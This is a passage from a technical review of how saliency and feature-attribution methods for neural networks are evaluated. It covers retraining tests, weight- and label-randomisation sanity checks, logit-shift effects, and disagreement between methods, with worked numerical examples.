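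Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) adapted the test in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Their version, DiffROAR, trains one network on images that keep only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked ones:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% - \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\%.$$

A positive value means that large gradients mark pixels useful for the task, and a random ranking scores about zero. On four image datasets, the gradients of normally trained networks often failed this test, while those of adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to cause errors, passed.

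To find out why, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which pixels were useful. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten digit, and the other contains a pattern that is the same in every picture. When the digit could be in either block, the gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both, although only one contained information about the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. A network that has to recognise digits in either place needs suitable weights for both, and the gradient reflects these weights even where the current picture has no digit. The researchers call this feature leakage and proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the problem.

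This is strong evidence against using a vanilla gradient map to show where the evidence is in a single image. But the gradient could still measure sensitivity accurately. If a small change to the uninformative block would alter the output, the gradient there should be large. Multiplying by the pixel values would remove the leakage only where the block is black.

Retraining tests can also underrate a method whose scores are right. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found that the sign of the scores is a main reason ROAR so often ranks methods with good theoretical support below simpler ones. If a researcher deletes the pixels with the highest positive scores for "dog" from a photograph of a dog, pixels with strongly negative scores remain, and they may also carry information about the label. A new network can learn from them,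 so its accuracy stays high and the method looks poor even if its scores were right. The paper proposes a modified procedure that avoids this problem, and variants that need much less computation. ROAR's result for integrated gradients, which produces signed scores, is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed. DiffROAR's test of the vanilla gradient doesn't have this problem, because it ranks pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring the sign.

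### The case for and against the vanilla gradient

The main advantage of the vanilla gradient is that it has no baseline, number of steps or propagation rule to choose, so a researcher can't tune it, even by accident, until the map looks right. Other methods' results can vary a lot with their settings. In *Playing the Network Backward*, LRP-γ scores 10.07 for pixel deletion on VGG-16 with the settings that best located objects, and 7.89 with the settings that did best on deletion. The gap between those two scores is more than twice the gap between the first and the vanilla gradient's 10.96. The vanilla gradient also has a simple meaning that holds for any differentiable network. It is fast, taking 0.02 seconds per image on the vision transformer, compared with 0.10 for AttnLRP and 1.12 for SmoothGrad. It also responds strongly when researchers randomise a network's weights, a test that the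 next section covers.

One argument against the vanilla gradient is that its pixel ranking changes so much between nearly identical images that it is a weak basis for claims about individual pixels. *Playing the Network Backward* also measures how much each method's map changes after adding small random noise to the image. On the vision transformer, the average change in the vanilla gradient map was 92% of the size of the map. SmoothGrad reduced this to 47%, but integrated gradients only to 83%.

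The other two arguments are saturation and the missing input value. Both matter in deletion tests, because deleting an input removes its whole contribution. Multiplying by the input addresses only the missing input value, which may be why it helps unevenly. For language models, integrated gradients or an LRP-type method is a better default for finding the words behind a prediction. The vanilla gradient suits questions about small changes better, such as which pixels an attacker should alter first.

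## Can a saliency map change when the model's behaviour does not?

Deletion and retention tests change the input but not the model. Researchers can also keep the input fixed, change the model and check whether the saliency map changes. The map should change if the model loses what it has learned, but stay the same if every prediction stays the same. Input times gradient, for example, violates the second requirement on the re-encoded digits of Kindermans and colleagues, where its maps changed but the predictions did not.

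### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the first requirement in two ways. In the weight test, they computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its output layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights were left, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact.

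In the label test, a new network was trained on the training images with their labels shuffled until it reached 95% accuracy on those labels. This network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with several measures. They computed Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels, on both the signed scores and their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches.

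| Method | Weights randomised from the output layer down | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Object still visible; rank correlation falls to about 0 with signs but stays high with absolute values | Signs change, but the digit is still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |

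In one case, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map of a child's hand X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and for one with entirely random weights. Part of this result was wrong because of a bug in the original code. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed that the bug kept the maps identical even after the randomisation had reached the early layers. In their own implementation, the map still did not change when they randomised only the last layer, which is enough to scramble the predictions.

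### How the input can keep a product map stable

If four pixels have values (0, 0, 1, 10), multiplying them by two unrelated gradients, (3, −2, 2, −1) and (−1, 4, −3, 2), gives (0, 0, 2, −10) and (0, 0, −3, 20). The absolute values of both products rank the pixels in the same order, even though every non-zero score has changed sign. If a map shows only absolute values, most of its pattern can come from the image rather than the gradient.

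This affected the first version of the weight test, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published as a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) examined its results for integrated gradients on MNIST digits in a note about that paper. Nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives them a score of zero for any network. Two maps of the same digit therefore share hundreds of zeros, which pushes the rank correlation of their absolute values close to 1.

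When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It did not drop further because both maps still contained the pixel values. Multiplying a digit by two sets of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424, so one would expect about 0.4 even from gradients that carry no information about the trained network. Keeping the signs reduced the correlation to zero. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues therefore reports results with and without signs.

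Some of this stability is legitimate. If black stands for absence, a black pixel contributes nothing in any network, so its score should be zero before and after randomisation. But a recognisable digit or bird in the map is not evidence that the network relied on it. A simple check is to multiply the same image by random numbers and see whether the result looks equally convincing.

Vanilla gradients avoid this problem but can also show the outlines of objects even in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this for a network with one convolutional filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform region the same ReLUs are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient. Even a random filter therefore produces a map that looks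 like an edge detector's output.

### Why many backward rules converge to the same map

Sixt and colleagues found that guided backpropagation is one of many methods whose maps barely depend on the later layers. Most of the others are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation or close relatives. These methods pass relevance backward by multiplying it at each layer by a matrix whose entries are the shares that each neuron passes to its inputs. A popular version, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions, so its matrices have no negative entries.

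Suppose two neurons stand for "cat" and "dog", and every layer below them has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An explanation of "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the two explanations are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The output layer can then change only the overall scale of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

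For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the VGG-16 network. Across 200 images, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1 with the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 with the others. Sixt and colleagues also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors. With almost all the modified rules, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 by the early layers.

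Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If the matrix above had 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, its columns would still sum to 1, but two layers would turn (1, 0) into (2.5, −1.5) and (0, 1) into (−1.5, 2.5). The basic LRP rule keeps negative contributions and doesn't converge, as expected, since it equals input times gradient in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT doesn't converge either, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

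Some researchers use the basic rule for the last few layers and a rule that favours positive contributions for the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16 the output being explained could then change the brightness of broad regions of the map, but not which details stood out within them. LRP-γ, which did best in the previous section's image tests, also favours positive contributions but keeps the negative ones. How far it converges probably depends on γ and on the network, and computing the map for a second class is an easy way to check.

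### Objections to the randomisation tests

Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do worse than the vanilla gradient in tests that randomise the model's weights, but better in tests that cover parts of the image. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared both tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. For the second test, they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured the drop in the prediction. Guided backpropagation and the LRP variants clearly beat the vanilla gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients on this test.

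Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the discrepancy. One is that noise lowers similarity. They prove that SSIM is lowest on average when the covariance is zero, among maps whose patches don't have a negative covariance. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score without using the network. Vanilla gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which gives them an advantage.

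The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's computation in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no output layer can make the grass matter, so a faithful map leaves the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one activation is ten times as large as another and both get random weights from the same zero-mean normal distribution, the larger one contributes more in about 94% of cases. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer may hardly affect the output. Binder and colleagues found that ResNet-34's class scores before and after such randomisation were strongly correlated.

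*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) supports this objection. After the last layer was randomised, the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.30 for both the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients, but 0.49 for removing one feature at a time (ablation). Ablation directly measures the effect of each removal in both networks, so its higher correlation can't mean that it depends less on the model than a gradient does. The size of the change in scores is therefore a poor measure of a method's quality.

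In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weight test. They first averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, which greatly raised the similarity scores of gradient methods but barely raised those of guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

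Their second version measures how much the entropy of the scores rises after full randomisation, instead of comparing maps. Under this measure, guided backpropagation moved above the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad. However, the entropy is computed from a histogram of the scores, which ignores their positions. If randomisation moved every high score from the dog to the grass, the histogram and the result would stay the same. A rise in entropy is therefore weak evidence that a map depends on the model, and I would not use it to overturn the earlier ranking.

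Whether a map seems to have changed can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure to change, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is often high for smooth maps without negative scores. For example, (5, 4) and (4, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the two patches in opposite orders.

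Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in these checks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the digit with any saliency method. They built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the vanilla gradient both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

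This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, though the evidence consists of example maps. It doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because training on the new task can change the early layers as well as the last one. The objections of Binder and colleagues don't refute Sixt and colleagues' finding either. The maps for "cat" and "dog" come from the same intact network, so neither noise nor features left over from the lower layers can explain why they are the same.

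### Same probabilities, different gradients

The vanilla gradient does well when researchers destroy what a network has learned, but it can violate the second requirement. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. With S for the logits, the new probability of class c is

$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}}=\frac{e^g e^{S_c}}{e^g\sum_k e^{S_k}}=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}=p_c.$$

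Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, but it changes the gradient of each logit from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, the saliency map can show almost anything.

Suppose a model's logits for "cat" and "dog" are 3x₁ and x₁, so x₂ has no effect. Adding 10x₂ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the gradient of the cat logit changes from (3, 0) to (3, 10), which makes x₂ look like the more important input. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because at (1, 1) the products are also 3 and 10. Integrated gradients and ablation, both with a zero baseline, give the same scores. The problem is the use of the cat logit as the target output, since it now depends on x₂ and the probabilities don't.

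*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a photograph classifier. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, but its logit heatmaps highlight the upper left corner whatever the picture shows. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities don't change.

This matters even for networks that nobody has tampered with, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't determine the part that all logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this part reflects how typical the image is of the training data, which could explain why logit gradients often outline objects. In support of this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, to strengthen or weaken the link. Strengthening it gave gradients that were better at finding pixels a network could do without. These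 gradients even found such pixels for an ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This also casts doubt on the pixel test, which apparently gives better scores to maps that find the object, whichever network they come from.

Hidden units can be rescaled in a similar way. Doubling the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights leaves all predictions the same. As with the switch from metres to centimetres, the unit's vanilla gradient changes but its activation times gradient does not. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies this kind of test to gradients with respect to the weights, and checks whether decisions such as which weights to prune stay the same.

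### Choosing the target output

Taking the difference between two logits removes the problem, because (S_c + g) − (S_d + g) = S_c − S_d. Using the log-probability also removes it. The gradient of the log-probability is ∇S_c − Σ p_k∇S_k, and because the probabilities sum to 1, adding g to every logit adds ∇g to both terms, which cancels. In the cat and dog example, the gradient of the logit difference is (2, 0) with or without the extra 10x₂.

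Like the probability, however, the log-probability saturates when the model is confident. With two classes,

$$\nabla\log p_c=(1-p_c)\,(\nabla S_c-\nabla S_d),$$

so at p_c = 0.9999 every score is a ten-thousandth of the score for the logit difference. The ranking within one input is the same for the vanilla gradient and for input times gradient, but averages over many inputs give confident predictions almost no weight. With more than two classes, one can use the log-odds, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), whose gradient is that of the log-probability divided by 1 − p_c. This avoids both the shift and the vanishing factor, and it doesn't require choosing a single competing class.

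Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all. Changing the target output is enough for most purposes, but they also describe a problem that this doesn't solve. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x₁) to the output changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by 10. The slope change affects both the vanilla gradient and input times gradient. Integrated gradients changes by at most 0.002, because the rises and falls cancel along the path.

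Researchers do not all take the gradient of the same output. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, use the log-probability and note that logits are more common. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that gradient methods perform quite differently on logits and on probabilities. Integration-based methods do better with logits, and methods based on class activation maps do better with probabilities. A comparison that gives one method logits and another probabilities therefore changes both the method and the output.

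### What a pass establishes

On the image networks in *Playing the Network Backward*, vanilla gradient maps were among those that changed most when the weights were fully randomised. The method therefore depends on the learned weights, but the paper warns that this doesn't make it faithful. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with two blocks, for example, the gradients highlighted the uninformative block because of weights the network had learned.

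A reference method must therefore pass the weight and label randomisation tests, but passing them is no reason to prefer the vanilla gradient to another method that also passes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise calls these tests necessary but not sufficient. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) adds that researchers should repeat the randomisation several times, in case two maps are similar by chance.

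A failure is more informative, but how much it matters depends on the claim. Sixt and colleagues point out that a map which doesn't depend on the later layers may still be useful for brain scans, where local signs of Alzheimer's disease are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence. The same map couldn't be used to explain why a network chose one diagnosis over another.

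## How much do saliency methods disagree, and when is it a real conflict?

Two saliency methods can give the same word very different scores for the same prediction without either being wrong. One may rank the word highly because a small change to it would alter the output, while the other may rank it low because deleting it would not. The methods conflict only if they measure the same thing and give incompatible results, so different scores alone don't establish a conflict.

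### Measuring agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies to learn what they would call a disagreement. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

Most of the 25 people looked at the top five to ten features. They saw a disagreement when two methods had different top features (21 people), gave a top feature opposite signs (19), or put the top features in a different order (18). Sixteen also cared whether the methods ordered two particular features the same way, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. Almost nobody compared the raw scores, because 24 thought scores from different methods were not comparable.

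Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose method A gives five words the scores (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and method B gives them (4, 5, 1, 2, 3). The table applies each measure to this example, with k = 2 for the measures that cover only the top k features.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-k overlap) | Share of the top k that the methods have in common | 1 |
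| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that they have in common with the same sign | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k in the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k in the same position with the same sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features in the same order | 0.6 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings | 0.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between each word's two ranks:

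$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The differences here are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, whose squares sum to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Both methods rank the same two words highest, but in a different order, and they disagree about much of the order below. A study that claims "the model relies mainly on these two words" should therefore report the top-2 overlap. If the claim is about the single most important word, the two sets of scores conflict.

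Agreement scores are also easier to interpret when compared with chance. For one of their datasets, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two random sets of five must have at least three features in common, and their average overlap is 71%. Two random rankings put the same feature in a given position only one time in seven, or 14%. Krishna and colleagues apply the same 75% cutoff to every measure expressed as a proportion, and treat anything lower as a non-trivial disagreement. With seven features, this cutoff accepts a feature agreement of 80%, which is barely above chance, but counts a rank agreement of 30% as a disagreement even though it is about twice the chance level.

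### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared the vanilla gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad with LIME and KernelSHAP, which need no gradients. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses its coefficients as scores. KernelSHAP does the same, but chooses the weights on the copies so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output across all possible orders of adding the features.

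Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted a commercial risk score from them. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other data were news sentences, which a recurrent network sorted by topic, and photographs, which ResNet-18 classified. For methods that depend on random samples or integration steps, the researchers either added samples or steps until the scores settled or used far more than is usually recommended, so numerical error is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

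On the tabular data, the gradient methods fell into two groups. Vanilla gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Every pair of methods from different groups disagreed much more. This held for every measure, every k, and both types of model that the gradient methods apply to, logistic regression and a neural network.

Logistic regression is a simple example of why saliency methods can disagree. The derivative of its output with respect to feature i is the weight wᵢ times a factor that all features share. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad therefore rank features by the size of wᵢ, which measures sensitivity, while input times gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline rank them by the size of wᵢxᵢ, which measures contribution. None of these rankings contains approximation error, so the two groups of methods disagree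 here only because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities.

Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more complex models are harder to explain, so the methods make different errors. That may be part of the reason, but non-linearity also makes the methods' correct answers differ. They also suggest that German Credit showed more disagreement than COMPAS because it has more features. Part of this difference is due to chance, since two random rankings match at a given position 1 time in 7 for COMPAS and 1 time in 20 for German Credit. When they added tabular datasets with up to 128 features and measured rank correlation and pairwise agreement, they saw no drastic change overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the dataset with the most features.

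For the news sentences, k was 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence. The vanilla gradient and input times gradient shared 61% of their top 11 words, when chance would give about 25%. Agreement looks much lower when the words must also be in the same position in the ranking. By that measure, most pairs of methods agreed on fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

The image results vary even more with the measure and the unit. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each photograph, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and their rankings were almost unrelated. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, for example, was 0.001. These two comparisons used different methods and different units, so we can't tell which was responsible for the gap. Rank correlation is also a harsh measure for pixels, because it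 gives the order of thousands of unimportant background pixels as much weight as the order of the few that matter.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. About half of them had taken part in the interviews. In 68% of the responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This is no estimate of how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked the cases for it. (An appendix gives the opposite criterion, that they picked the case with the highest rank correlation, which is probably a slip.)

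The participants' judgements matched the two groups of methods. Everyone who compared the vanilla gradient with SmoothGrad thought the two methods agreed at least somewhat, and everyone who compared it with integrated gradients thought they disagreed.

When the explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and input times gradient in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is worrying because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't. One participant noticed that input times gradient gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. A participant who rejected that explanation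 because it looked wrong would miss any such bias.

The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of participants resolve disagreements by ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve them, but it covers only the 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Twelve of them make up the 86%, with seven relying on personal rules of thumb and five having no clear approach. The other two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. The figure is suggestive, but the sample is small.

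### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains much of this disagreement. According to Krishna and colleagues' summary, the common methods all approximate the model with a linear function near the input, but they use different neighbourhoods and different measures of error.

If a gradient varies over a region, the single vector closest to it in mean squared error is its average. The gradient methods differ in the region they average over. For the vanilla gradient it is only the input itself, for SmoothGrad it is a cloud of noisy copies of the input, and for integrated gradients it is the line from the baseline to the input.

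In the earlier example of f(a) = a² at a = 3, the gradient of 6 overstates the effect of a drop to zero by a factor of two, while the average slope of 3 gives the exact effect. But for a rise of 0.1, a slope of 6 gives an increase of 0.6, close to the true 0.61, while a slope of 3 gives only 0.3. No straight line through this point is best for both changes. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this and recommend choosing the neighbourhood first, then the method that best approximates the model within it.

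This advice replaces "which method is right?" with a testable question, but the user still has to choose a neighbourhood. To find out whether a loan applicant could get a different decision by earning slightly more, the user needs a small neighbourhood around that applicant. Explaining what produced the present score requires a baseline and a justification for choosing it.

### Matching the methods before comparing them

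*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces disagreements to choices that papers often leave unstated, such as the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, and the meaning of a feature's absence. Its running example is f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because x₁ already has its input value in the baseline. Only the baseline differs between the two cases, and in both the scores correctly add up to the change in the output.

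The survey proposes a procedure for investigating such cases. A researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, because scores for pixels can't be compared with scores for regions, and a map for a logit can't be compared with a map for a probability. The researcher then compares the methods' baselines and their rules for handling absent features, and finally measures numerical error by running each method again with more steps or samples. The researcher should report that the methods substantively disagree only if they pass all of these checks.

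This procedure would clear up many published disagreements with little effort, but the principle behind it is too broad. According to the survey, a disagreement between methods that make different choices "reflects the choices, not the model", but it can reflect both. For example, input times gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline use different paths, but they can differ only if the model's gradient changes between zero and the input.

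Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, make use of this kind of information. They study methods related to Shapley values, not gradients, and attribute disagreement to two sources. One is the way a method divides up interactions between features. The other is the way it handles features that are correlated in the data. Their example is the model

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where x₂ and x₃ are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, x₁ averages zero, and x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is.

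The effect of x₁ on its own, averaged over the other features, is 0 because the two values of x₂ cancel. Its effect when all the other features are known is 3x₁x₂. A method based on the first quantity would score x₁ as irrelevant, while a method based on the second could rank it first. Among cases with x₂ = 1, both effects are 3x₁ and the disagreement disappears.

The score for x₄ depends on how a method handles correlation between features. If the method replaces the other features without regard to x₄, the score is 2x₄. If it keeps them consistent with x₄, the score also includes credit for the information x₄ carries about x₃. In this example, the two scores agree once x₃ is held fixed.

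GRANITE automatically searches for regions where two chosen explanations agree by repeatedly splitting the data. The splits show which features interact or depend on each other, so a disagreement between well-specified methods can be worth investigating.

Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. This could help a company that has to give customers consistent explanations. But it produces a different model, so the agreement can't show which explanation was right for the original one. Because agreement can be trained in, it is weak evidence of accuracy on its own, as it is when two methods reduce to the same formula.

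### What complete methods can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including two widely used ones, integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when one model is a weighted sum of two others, the method's scores for that model are the same weighted sum of its scores for the other two. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

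Under these conditions, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly.

An example with one input shows why. The functions x², 2x − x² and 4x − 3x² are all 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in each case. Their slopes at the input are 2, 0 and −2, so a small increase in x would raise the first output, leave the second almost unchanged and lower the third. The score of 1 doesn't distinguish these cases. With several inputs, a method that only had to be complete could signal the difference by shifting credit between features, so the theorem also needs linearity.

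The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. By definition, the vanilla gradient measures the effect of a small change. Input times gradient is complete only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases. Falling outside the theorem doesn't show that these methods are good in general, because they have other weaknesses, such as saturation.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates the theorem by citing it as proof that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. The theorem concerns what one can infer from a given set of scores, and doesn't require any two methods to differ. It also doesn't show that integrated gradients usually misleads about local behaviour, only that the method's properties don't rule this out. If a vanilla gradient and an integrated gradients score point in opposite directions, and the question is about a small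 change, the theorem is a good reason to trust the gradient or to make the change and run the model.

### Disagreement from resolution and display

Some disagreements between saliency methods come from how the scores are ranked after they are computed. Suppose a gradient is (−3, 2, 1). The first feature ranks first by absolute value but last by signed value, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.5. Taking absolute values for one method and keeping signs for the other can therefore make the methods appear to disagree even when their scores are identical.

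Resolution has a similar effect. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, joined four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and computed maps for one class at a time. They measured the share of each map's positive scores that fell on the photograph of that class, so a map that spreads its scores evenly gets 25%.

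They then asked whether integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did well on the same grids. On VGG19, the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation results was only 0.34, but it rose to 0.80 after they blurred the integrated gradients maps. The higher correlation shows that the methods tend to succeed and fail on the same grids, but it is only weak evidence that they mark the same pixels. Two maps that each put 70% of their positive score on a photograph of a dog count as equal, even if one highlights the head and the other the tail.

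Blurring can matter this much because neighbouring pixels often have scores of opposite sign. Suppose four pixels in the correct photograph have scores of 5, −4, 5 and −4, and four in another photograph have 4, −5, 4 and −5. The positive scores sum to 10 and 8, so the correct photograph has 56% of the positive total. Averaging each group gives 0.5 and −0.5, so the correct photograph then has all of the positive total. The blurred map uses the same scores but shows the net contribution of each area, which is closer to what Grad-CAM's coarse grid shows.

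The improvement varied a lot between networks and methods. The table shows the correlation with Grad-CAM before blurring and at the blur level that gave the highest correlation. It comes from a separate analysis, so the VGG19 figures differ slightly from those above.

| Network | Method | Without blurring | With the best blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| VGG19 | Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.44 |
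| ResNet-152 | Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-152 | Input times gradient | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Blurring doesn't make just any two maps agree, since the last row differs from the first. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation caused the difference. It centres the values that enter the next layer, which scrambles the signs of individual contributions and moves information into the biases, where input times gradient can't show it. ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation, but the standard VGG19 doesn't. When they tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer systematically improved how well input times gradient located the correct photograph. This supports their explanation and suggests that the remaining disagreement on ResNet-152 isn't only a result of how the maps are displayed.

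The methods also usually explain different parts of the network. Researchers apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, so it covers only the few steps between that layer and the output, whereas they apply integrated gradients to the pixels, so it covers every layer. When Rao and colleagues applied both to the last convolutional layer, the two methods located the correct photograph about equally well, and all the methods tested were moderately to strongly correlated with one another.

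Part of this agreement is built in, because little more than a weighted sum follows the last convolutional layer in many networks, and methods that multiply activations by gradients give nearly the same scores for a weighted sum. Agreement at this layer covers only the network's final step, so it doesn't show that either method is reliable at the level of pixels.

### When one map is demonstrably wrong

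Some disagreements remain even when the output, the layer and the question are all the same. To settle them, a researcher needs to know which parts of the input the model could have used. Rao and colleagues ensured this by giving each of the four photographs in the grid its own classifier, with no connection to the other photographs. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, but the top left classifier still can't be affected by anything in the bottom right.

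At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM still highlighted both photographs. Because it averages the gradient over each feature map, it gives scores to positions where the gradient is zero. Input times gradient doesn't average, so the disconnected photograph got no score. If both maps are meant to show which parts of the image affected this output, they are in real conflict, and Grad-CAM is wrong.

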